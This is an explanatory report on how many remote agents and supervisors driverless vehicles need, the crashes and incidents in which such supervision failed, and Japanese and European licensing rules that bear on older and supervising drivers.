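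These figures are already dated. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site relaying an investigation by Fast Company, reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 cars and provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, but it gives no new number of agents. Dividing the new fleet size by the earlier figure of 70 agents would give about 57 cars per agent, but that ratio would be wrong if Waymo has hired more agents. Nobody appears to have published newer ratios for WeRide or Pony.

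Adding more cars per agent saves fewer agents each time. For every 1,000 cars, a company that goes from 10 cars per agent to 40 needs 25 agents instead of 100. Going from 40 to 80 saves only another 12 or 13. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that about 8,000 commercial robotaxis were in service worldwide after 2025. At 40 cars per agent, they would need 200 agents on duty, or about 840 on the payroll. Remote assistance jobs will therefore replace only a small fraction of driving jobs. Waymo told Markey that its agents are a small part of the staff who support its cars, and that each city also has hundreds of mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and test drivers.

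### How many vehicles one person can support

Researchers studied this question for robots and military drones before robotaxis existed. Their basic measure is called fan-out:

vehicles per person = time a vehicle can go without help ÷ time needed to help it + 1

If a car can go for 60 minutes without help and then needs one minute, one person could in theory support 61 cars. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell showed why this is too optimistic. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because she needs time to work out what is happening, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They added this waiting time to the time needed for help:

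vehicles per person = time without help ÷ (time needed for help + waiting time) + 1

Including one minute of waiting cuts the predicted number of cars per supervisor from 61 to 31. In drone simulations, including waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent. The number still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions, mainly because they lost situation awareness.

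A robotaxi agent has an easier job in some respects. A car that sends a request can't go unnoticed as a silent drone can, and an agent in a pool doesn't have to remember what 40 cars were doing. But the agent starts each request without knowing what happened before it. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021), researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, worked on this problem in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*. They designed a workstation for people who assist driverless buses and had control-centre staff evaluate it. Such an evaluation can show whether people understand the screens, but not how many buses one person could support through an eight-hour shift.

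For a pool of agents, the sum is the same as for a telephone call centre:

agents busy = active cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose, with invented inputs, that 3,000 cars are active, each sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute. On average, 50 agents are busy. If each car sends a request every 45 minutes instead, the number rises to 67. A company with 70 agents at their desks might seem to have enough in both cases. But requests arrive at random, and a standard formula for telephone exchanges, known as Erlang C, gives the chance that all 70 are busy when a new one comes in. The average wait follows from it:

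average wait = chance of waiting × minutes per request ÷ (agents − agents busy)

| Each car sends a request every | Agents needed on average | Requests that wait | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 50 | 0.5% | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 45 minutes | 67 | 59% | 11 seconds |
| 40 minutes | 75 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

If requests rise by a third, most cars have to wait, whereas almost none did before. If requests rise slightly further, the queue grows by five cars a minute for as long as the rate stays up. After an hour, about 300 cars would be waiting, and the next one would wait more than four minutes. In practice the queue would grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send further requests. Even with requests up by only a third, the agents could no longer keep up if five of the 70 took a break.

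Small services need more agents per car to answer requests as quickly as large ones. In the first case, splitting the 70 agents into seven separate offices of ten, each with a seventh of the cars, would raise the share of requests that wait from 0.5 per cent to about 24 per cent. An agent who is free in one office could not help a car that belongs to another. This may partly explain why WeRide needs far more staff per car in Saudi Arabia, though a new service is also likely to be more cautious.

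The table assumes that cars request help independently of one another. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) instead modelled a support centre where requests arrive in large batches, and calculated how many agents it needs to keep the risk of overload below a chosen level. Batches are more realistic, since a football match, a snowstorm or a fault in new software can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

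### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also sends an agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. The company had adopted this precaution when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The precaution had worked in smaller power cuts.

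Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to fetch the cars, including some that were parked out of the way.

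A surge of this kind could overwhelm the agents, as a calculation with invented inputs illustrates. If 800 cars kept meeting dark signals, each might send a request every six minutes. At one minute per request, they would keep 133 agents busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty when it wrote to Markey two months later, and they also served all its other cities. Waymo has not said how many requests it received, and its count of 1,593 stops doesn't measure the surge directly because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion.

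City records show that a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. The ambulance crew first called the company's hotline for emergency services at 5:28, called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come, and arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Stationary Waymo cars also blocked public transport at least seven times. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its staff were too busy to report many others.

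The surge therefore overloaded both the agents who answer cars and those who answer the emergency services. It also put pressure on field staff. The city infers that up to 64 cars needed somebody to come and move them. If each retrieval took 45 minutes in heavy traffic (an invented figure), all 64 would take 48 hours of work, or four hours for a company with a dozen people nearby. A remote agent could answer 45 one-minute questions in the time that one retrieval takes. A company that adds remote staff but no field staff will still leave cars in the road.

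Adding agents might not have cleared every junction either. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody then has to decide which car should move first, which is difficult if each agent sees only the request from the one car they are handling.

Waymo has since changed the cars more than the staffing. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. An alert also warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Focusing on the cars seems sensible, because a company can't keep hundreds of agents idle for one evening a year. Zoox instead monitors how busy its agents are and offers fewer robotaxis when they are stretched. That prevents new trips from adding to the load but doesn't help the cars already stuck.

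A rule for blackouts will not help in every emergency. SFMTA says that in an earlier episode, in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo five times without an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text message. KQED reports another Waymo traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, after the company had announced its improvements. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to prove that their cars could cope with an earthquake. Cummings, the drone researcher who later advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake might also cut the mobile network, in which case adding remote staff would not help.

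Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that Tesla has used the power cut to argue that its American support staff are more reliable than Waymo's. The comparison is weak because Tesla said in the same filing that its service relied on drivers inside the cars as well as on remote operators. A driver in the car can get through a junction where the traffic lights are out without asking anyone, wherever the remote staff are.

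### Three carts in a Japanese village

Eiheiji, a rural town with an ageing population in Fukui Prefecture, Japan, may be a better place than San Francisco to test what driverless vehicles could do for a 78-year-old who has stopped driving. San Francisco has many robotaxis, but it also has many other ways to get around. In Eiheiji, small electric carts follow a guide wire along about 2 km of a former railway line, at no more than 12 km/h. From March 2021 they ran at Level 3, with one person watching three carts remotely. In May 2023 the service became the first in Japan to carry passengers at Level 4.

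Eiheiji has one person for three carts and Waymo has one agent for every 43 cars, but the jobs differ, so the ratios alone don't show which service is more efficient. Waymo's agents answer questions, whereas the person in Eiheiji is responsible for particular vehicles and watches them on screens. A service this small also can't spread its requests over a large pool. Using one person for three carts saves two drivers when all three are running, but none on a quiet winter weekday when one cart would be enough. The service still needs somebody nearby who can fetch a cart that has broken down.

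In October 2023, a cart carrying passengers touched a bicycle left beside the route because its image recognition had failed to identify the riderless bicycle as an obstacle. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service until March 2024. Remote agents who wait for requests would not have prevented the collision, since a cart does not send a request about an obstacle it has not recognised. The remote supervisor could have prevented it only by looking at the right screen, noticing the bicycle and stopping the cart in time, and people do this kind of watching badly at Level 2.

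## Accident investigations in which a human supervisor failed

Supervisors who watch screens, as in Eiheiji, can miss a danger, and agents who wait for questions can give wrong answers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated both kinds of failure. It looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame and cannot force anyone to act. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that transport companies typically adopt its recommendations. But Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has not responded satisfactorily to many of the Board's recommendations on automated cars.

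### Tempe: a paid operator in a test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the safety operator.

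The 44-year-old operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
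| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
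| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber included the one-second pause to prevent violent stops for false alarms. When only very hard braking could avoid a collision, the system waited for the operator to take over, but did not alert her. If the collision had become unavoidable by the end of that second, the system still did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. These choices left the operator as almost the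 only safeguard against a mistake by Uber's system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the pedestrian's path. The Board calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. It seems to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car needed to stop, which is too strict, because a car covers less ground while it brakes. A rough calculation by distance gives:

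time to react = (243 feet − 73 feet to stop) ÷ 66 feet per second ≈ 2.6 seconds

Suppose, for illustration, that an alert driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian and brake. She would stop in time by either calculation. The 78-year-old woman, who needs an extra second, would stop too late by the Board's calculation but just in time by the other.

The operator was not watching attentively. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. According to streaming records, a television show was playing throughout the trip. On the first lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this.

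About 19 minutes earlier, while the show was already streaming, the system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She had therefore managed the Level 3 task of taking over when warned, at least once, but she failed at the Level 2 task of noticing a danger without a warning.

### Uber's decisions on staffing and monitoring

Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017. The second sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, arguing that a new tablet made logging simple enough. The change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The Board saw the second person as an extra observer and a reminder of the operator's duties. Operators would also find it harder to watch television beside a colleague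 who was supposed to report it.

Uber had a camera facing each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because they checked so little video, nobody can tell how many others did the same. NTSB investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had received a reward for her performance.

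The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Complacency here means watching too little because the system seldom fails. Research cited by the Board shows that people detect failures less reliably when they are rare, which supports Bainbridge's argument that better automation can make the supervisor's job harder.

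When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph.

### Mountain View: a private driver using Autopilot

Five days after the Tempe crash, a 38-year-old man was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on a motorway in Mountain View, California. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed. He had no employer overseeing how he used it and no colleague beside him. Like any Level 2 driver, he had to supervise the system constantly and know its limits.

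NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the following sequence:

1. At 8:59 am he left home.
2. Nearly half an hour later, he approached a point where a lane leaves the motorway on the left. A paved triangle, not meant for traffic, separates that lane from the one he was in.
3. Autopilot steered left into the triangle without alerting him.
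4. The car did not detect the crash cushion at the far end, so it accelerated towards the cruising speed he had set.
5. At 9:27 am it hit the cushion at almost 71 mph. The forward collision warning had not sounded and the emergency braking had not acted.
6. He died in hospital at 1:02 pm.

The triangle is 630 feet long, so a car travelling at 65 mph crosses it in less than seven seconds. The driver did not steer or brake. The Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. It was less certain about the distraction than in Tempe, where it had video of the operator's face.

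The car monitored the driver's attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel, as the Volvos in the camera studies did. The Board called this method ineffective. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot in Williston, Florida, the Board had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to develop better ways of detecting inattention. In 2020 it rated Tesla's response unacceptable.

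In its statement of the probable cause, the Board listed first that Autopilot steered the car into the triangle, and then that the driver failed to correct it. The broken crash cushion also contributed to his death. An earlier collision had put it out of order 11 days before, and the highway patrol had not reported the damage. The Board thinks the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had worked.

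NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes two similar crashes from 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars using partial automation ran into stopped vehicles. In the Philadelphia case, the Board examined both alcohol and the limits of driver monitoring. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* adds that no performance standards exist for such monitoring.

### Austin: a wrong answer from Michigan

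At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on a five-lane road in Austin, Texas. A school bus facing west had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the stop arms, and so did the car behind it. Nobody was hurt.

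The agent only had to answer a question about one scene, and the car was standing still, so there was no danger in taking a few more seconds. The Board has not said what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong. The question may have contributed, because it asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. If the agent saw a still picture, the flashing lights might have been dark at that moment, although the stop arms should have been visible. The other cars driving past may also have made the bus look as if it was not loading.

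The Board had added no findings to its public account by September 2026. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, while Koopman expects 12 to 24 months.

Waymo says it finished a software fix for its wider school bus problem on 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Judging whether the fix helped would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents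 It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post.

Waymo blamed a software fault for earlier cases in which its cars stopped for a bus and then drove on, so the car in Austin might have driven on even if the agent had answered correctly.

### Could the car have rejected the answer?

The companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars reject unsafe advice. But in Austin the car's path may well have been clear, and the danger was that a child might step into it.

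The car could still have given some weight to its own suspicion. Let p be the car's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active, and let e be the chance that an agent gives the wrong answer. Then:

chance that the signals are active after a "No" = p × e ÷ [p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e)]

As an invented example, suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents give one wrong answer in 100. After an agent answers "No", there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the signals are active, so a car that always drove on would pass a loading bus in about one in 12 such cases. A second "No" from another agent would cut the chance to about 0.1 per cent if the agents' mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same poor picture might well make the same mistake.

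Waiting until the bus drives away would be safer and would usually do little harm. The car could require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "No" could kill a child while a wrong "Yes" would hold up traffic.

The car was standing still and the agent was in the United States, so neither distance nor foreign staffing explains this error. But one mistake by an agent in Michigan does not show that Waymo's agents in the Philippines are as accurate as its American ones.

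Austin's school district had already asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Koopman suggests the company could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. That might have prevented the error in Austin, but the Tempe crash shows that a safety driver also needs supervision.

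### Santa Monica: the work after a collision

On 23 January 2026, 11 days after the incident in Austin, another empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is also preliminary. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

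Waymo says the car braked to less than 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that its own model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. With them there, a careful human driver might have approached more slowly, which would make the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

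The girl walked to the kerb herself and reported minor injuries. Nothing published suggests that a remote agent failed or could have prevented the collision, but a person was still needed afterwards. An agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

A human driver could have got out to see how badly the girl was hurt. A remote agent has to rely on cameras, microphones and bystanders, even when deciding whether to move the car. The agent has to know where an injured person is before moving the car, because the person may be underneath. In Tempe, the impact pushed the pedestrian under the SUV, which carried her along. The NTSB has not said how soon the agent in Novi called for help or how they checked that the car could move safely. NHTSA plans to examine Waymo's response after the impact.

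### Watching and answering fail in different ways

The Tempe operator and the Mountain View driver failed to watch for a danger that came without a warning. In Austin, the car directed the agent's attention to the right scene but the agent gave a wrong answer, a failure that needs a different remedy.

An eye-tracking camera could have shown that the Tempe operator was looking away long before the crash, but it would have shown nothing wrong in Novi if the agent was looking at the screen. Emergency braking can limit the harm when a supervisor stops watching, provided it recognises the obstacle, which Tesla's system did not. It would not have stopped the Waymo from passing the bus in a clear lane. When the problem is that agents answer the car's questions wrongly, better remedies are clearer questions, video instead of still images, and a second opinion when the agent's answer conflicts with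 what the car has detected.

Wrong answers should also be easier to count than lapses of attention. A company can record each answer and compare it with video from the car, whereas a driver may look away hundreds of times without appearing in a crash record. But even accurate agents will make many mistakes in a large fleet. If agents gave 20,000 answers a day and were wrong once in 1,000 (invented figures), they would give 20 wrong answers a day. Most might only delay a car, but a few could be as serious as the one in Austin.

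Old age does not appear to have contributed to any of these failures. The Tempe operator was 44 and the Mountain View driver 38, and the Board ruled out fatigue and impairment by alcohol or drugs in both cases. Nobody has published the Novi agent's age. The Coventry simulator experiment suggests that a 78-year-old woman might watch the road more carefully than the Tempe operator did and still respond too late.

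### How often supervisors prevent harm

Investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. They can show how a supervisor failed, but not how often supervisors succeed. For that, somebody would have to count the dangers they caught as well as those they missed:

success rate = dangers caught ÷ (dangers caught + dangers missed)

Suppose ten accident reports each describe a danger that a human supervisor missed. If supervisors caught 990 other dangers, their success rate was 99 per cent, but if they caught only ten others, it was 50 per cent. The reports could look the same in both cases.

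Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in about a year and a half of automated driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the operator steered away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one, which may count as a successful intervention. The list omits collisions that operators avoided altogether, so it cannot show how useful the operators were.

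The Austin figures have a similar gap, because neither Waymo nor Koopman gives the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met there, or separates software errors from agents' errors. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and points out that human drivers in the district had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars may nevertheless break the school bus rules about ten times as often as human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Most of the known cases come from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations. Nobody reports the cases in which an agent correctly tells a car to wait behind a stop arm.

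Companies could estimate how often supervisors prevent harm by recording every intervention and simulating what the car would have done without it. The NTSB says companies in the United States are not required to record how an automated system was operating, so outsiders may have no data to check the estimates.

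## Laws that set conditions for older drivers and for supervisors

Japan has come closest to writing gradual assistance for older drivers into law. In May 2022 it introduced a licence that restricts the holder to cars with certain safety systems. Kagawa Prefectural Police (2025) told licensing staff in a circular that the licence is meant to give drivers who feel uneasy at the wheel a middle option between driving any car and giving up their licence.

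A car qualifies if the transport minister has certified the performance of both its automatic emergency braking and its pedal-error control, or if its emergency braking meets the legal standard that Japan began to apply to new models in November 2021. *What an ageing world can learn from Japan's campaign to get seniors*, by Tochibayashi and Ota, gives pedal-error control as an example of the equipment a holder's car must have. But a car that meets the braking standard doesn't need it, and neither does a car with a manual gearbox.

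Both functions belong to Level 0. A leaflet from Fukui Prefecture reminds licence holders that these cars do not drive themselves, that the systems may not work properly above a certain speed, and that drivers must keep checking their surroundings. The licence therefore requires a car that can intervene in an emergency, but not one that takes over any of the driving. This fits the theoretical argument for adding single functions that nobody has to supervise.

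Anyone with an ordinary licence can apply, at any age, and the police add the restriction only at the driver's request. Before the licence existed, a police official told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (*Elderly drivers to get help from technology*) that requiring it for everyone aged 75 and over was not realistic, and that the government hoped incentives would persuade people whose abilities were declining to apply.

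### Why a driver might not apply

The rules give people little reason to apply for the limited licence, and it is unclear how many people hold one. NLI Research Institute (2023) reports that 273,206 people aged 75 or over, or 4.48 per cent of licence holders that age, gave up their licences in 2022. A later news report, 日本時事新聞's *75歳以上の運転技能検査に「方向変換」、2027年6月から 改正府令を公布、意見34件で修正なし* (2026), gives police figures for older drivers who took and passed a driving test, but not for holders of limited licences.

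A woman of 78 with an ordinary licence can already drive a car with emergency braking. If she takes the limited licence, she can still drive that car, but she commits an offence if she drives her daughter's older one. The Kagawa circular mentions no discount or easier renewal for taking the limited licence. To have the restriction lifted, she must pay for an examination by the public safety commission, which oversees the police, or take a course at an approved driving school.

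A driver who takes the limited licence may also lose the right to drive larger vehicles. Many older drivers passed their test when an ordinary licence covered vehicles of up to eight tonnes, and their licences still do. They have to give up that right before they can take the limited licence. According to 香川県運転免許センター, Kagawa's licence centre, they are then held to the present ordinary licence's limit of 3.5 tonnes, even if they later have the restriction lifted.

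Cost is another obstacle, because drivers without an eligible car have to buy one. A 79-year-old man in rural Yamagata told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he drove to work every day but that a new car was a heavy burden at his age. A briefing document from Aichi Prefecture lists 129 eligible Japanese models in August 2022, but a subsidy for buying such cars had ended in November 2021, six months before the licence began. Some local authorities went on subsidising pedal-error devices for older cars, but safety equipment fitted after purchase does not make a car eligible.

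The restricted licence may still suit someone who wants to commit in advance to not going back to an older car, either because she expects to become less careful or because she wants to reassure her family. That is a fairly unusual reason to apply for one, and a family could get much the same result by selling the old car.

### Pedal-error control in every new car

Japan's next measure applies to new cars, so it does not depend on older drivers applying for anything. According to Japan Today, the transport ministry announced in June 2025 that passenger cars with automatic transmission made in Japan after 1 September 2028 must have pedal-error control. Imported cars must have it a year later.

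Some systems react only to an obstacle close to the car, while others infer from the driver's behaviour that she has pressed the wrong pedal. Toyota's version limits sudden acceleration unless there are signs that the driver intended it, such as recent braking, an uphill slope or a turn signal.

A system that reacts only to nearby obstacles may not correct a pedal error when the way ahead is clear. In June 2025 a woman in her nineties in Hokkaido pressed the accelerator by mistake, sped out of a car park into the street, hit another car and ended up against the side of a café. Such a system might not have stopped her from leaving the car park. One that judged her pedal use might have, but it could also hold back a driver who needs to cross a junction quickly.

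Tochibayashi and Ota report that 90 per cent of new cars in Japan already have pedal-error control, so the rule will add it to only about one new car in ten. The rule does not cover cars already on the road, which older people may keep for many years.

Pedal-error control could also prevent only a limited number of deaths. 日本時事新聞 reports that drivers pressed the wrong pedal in 46 fatal crashes in 2025, and that 31 of those drivers were 75 or over. Steering and pedal errors of all kinds accounted for 120 fatal crashes in that age group, a little over 30 per cent of its total. That puts the total at a little under 400, of which wrong-pedal crashes made up about 8 per cent. Most of the group's fatal crashes would therefore still happen even if every car had a perfect system. In June 2025, a 99-year-old who had passed his licence renewal, including the cognitive test, drove the wrong way through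 a motorway tunnel at 20 km/h. Pedal-error control does not address that kind of mistake.

### A driving test that takes no account of the car

Japan also tests older people's driving directly. A driver who will be 75 or over when her licence expires, and who has committed certain offences such as running a red light, must pass a practical test to renew it. She starts with 100 points, loses some for each error, and passes if she has at least 70 left. In 2025, 165,756 people had to take the test and 145,935 passed.

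Passing the test does not guarantee safe driving. The police followed 5,270 people who passed in the summer of 2023 and 8,233 drivers aged 75 and over who did not have to take it. Over two years, those who had passed had more than twice as many injury crashes per head as the others. TBS NEWS DIG's *75歳以上の高齢ドライバー「運転技能検査」強化へ アクセル・ブレーキの確認項目を追加 一時停止も減点引き上げ 来年からの実施目指す 警察庁* reports about three times as many, apparently because it compares everyone who took the test, not only those who passed, with those who did not have to.

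Neither figure shows that the test is useless. Everyone who took it had a record of offences, so this group would probably have crashed more often anyway. Only 81 of the 5,270, or 1.5 per cent, had a crash in the two years. But 26 of those 81 had lost points in the test for not stopping properly, which suggests that examiners saw a real weakness but did not fail the drivers for it. A panel of experts has recommended a larger deduction for driving past a stop line into the junction.

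From June 2027 the test will also include reversing the car while turning it, as when backing into a garage. Police believe that older drivers often press the wrong pedal because they panic, and this manoeuvre makes them steer and look around while switching between the pedals. In a trial with about 150 people, adding two more exercises along with reversing made the test about one and a half times as long, so the panel chose reversing alone to leave time for safety advice afterwards.

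A driver who fails the test cannot get the limited licence instead, because it is only a condition attached to an ordinary licence. That makes sense for most of the test, since emergency braking will not make a driver obey a red light or stop before a junction. The reversing exercise is an exception, because pedal-error control partly corrects the mistake that the exercise is meant to reveal. A driver who fails only because of that exercise might reasonably keep a licence restricted to cars with pedal-error control. The present limited licence would not impose that restriction, since it also allows cars without pedal-error control.

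### Limits on distance and daylight

Other places restrict where or when an older person may drive. Before Japan created its limited licence, its police studied such restrictions in seven countries. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Germany had a licence that kept drivers within a certain distance of home and was introducing one that limited people with poor eyesight to driving in daylight. Iowa was introducing restrictions by area and time.

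Licences throughout the European Union use numeric codes to record such limits. Code 61 restricts the holder to driving in daylight, 62 to driving within a set radius of home or inside a particular area, and 67 to driving off motorways. Other codes require a driver with a physical disability to use a car with suitable equipment, such as modified brakes or steering. European law therefore already allows a licence to depend on the car, though authorities use this mainly for drivers who can't operate standard controls.

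Limiting driving to daylight suits people whose main difficulty is glare at night, and limiting it to a set distance from home suits people who drive well on familiar roads but get confused elsewhere. Neither limit helps much with drivers who need an extra second at busy junctions, because they also meet busy junctions near home during the day.

A distance limit may also prevent fewer crashes than the cut in driving suggests. Take a driver who covers 4,000 km a year on motorways and 4,000 km in town, with one crash per million kilometres on motorways and four in town (all invented figures):

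expected crashes before the limit = 4,000 × 1/1,000,000 + 4,000 × 4/1,000,000 = 0.020 a year

expected crashes after it = 4,000 × 4/1,000,000 = 0.016 a year

If the limit ends her motorway trips, it halves her driving but reduces her crashes by only a fifth. Her crash rate rises from 2.5 to 4 per million kilometres, so a study that measured crashes per kilometre would make the limit look harmful. A motorway ban would also keep her off the roads where most Level 2 and Level 3 systems work. If she made the same trips on ordinary roads, she might crash more often than before.

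Nasvadi and Wister (2009) studied insurance records from British Columbia in *Do restricted driver's licenses lower crash risk among older drivers?* They found that older drivers with restricted licences were less likely to cause a crash than those without restrictions, and kept driving for longer. This is encouraging because people with restrictions usually have some impairment and might have crashed more often. But the study did not assign restrictions at random, and the lower risk may be partly because people who accept a daylight-only licence had already stopped driving at night. The result also can't show whether the particular limits used in Germany or Iowa prevent crashes.

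### What the law expects of the person in the car

A person who uses Level 2 automation is the driver. She needs a valid licence and must be fit to drive for the whole journey, including when the car steers.

At Level 3, German law treats the person who switches the system on as the driver. She may turn away from the traffic, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car issues a takeover request. She must also take over without a request if it is obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer work as intended. This second duty leaves her with a little of the supervision required at Level 2. A driver who is reading may not notice a problem that the car has missed, and a 78-year-old may not recognize circumstances that a 35-year-old would find obvious.

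Japan has allowed Level 3 driving since April 2020, but the driver may look at a phone or screen only if she can take over immediately. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who could take control while the car drives itself. The Act protects this person from prosecution for how the car drives, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must resume driving when the car properly signals her to.

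Laws that require a supervisor to take over from an automated car rely on the ordinary driving licence to show that she can. Japan's practical test for older drivers examines stopping, keeping to a set speed, turning, obeying signals and mounting a low step, but not taking over from an automated car. Someone could pass it easily and still take too long to put down a book and make sense of the road. Li and colleagues recommended a takeover test after their simulator experiments. A regulator that adopted one would have to set a pass mark, and the experiments give little basis for choosing it.

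### Travelling alone in a private Level 4 car

A passenger in a robotaxi, like a passenger in an ordinary taxi, needs no licence. Whether someone unfit to drive may travel alone in her own Level 4 car is less straightforward, because an owner may have duties even if she never touches the controls.

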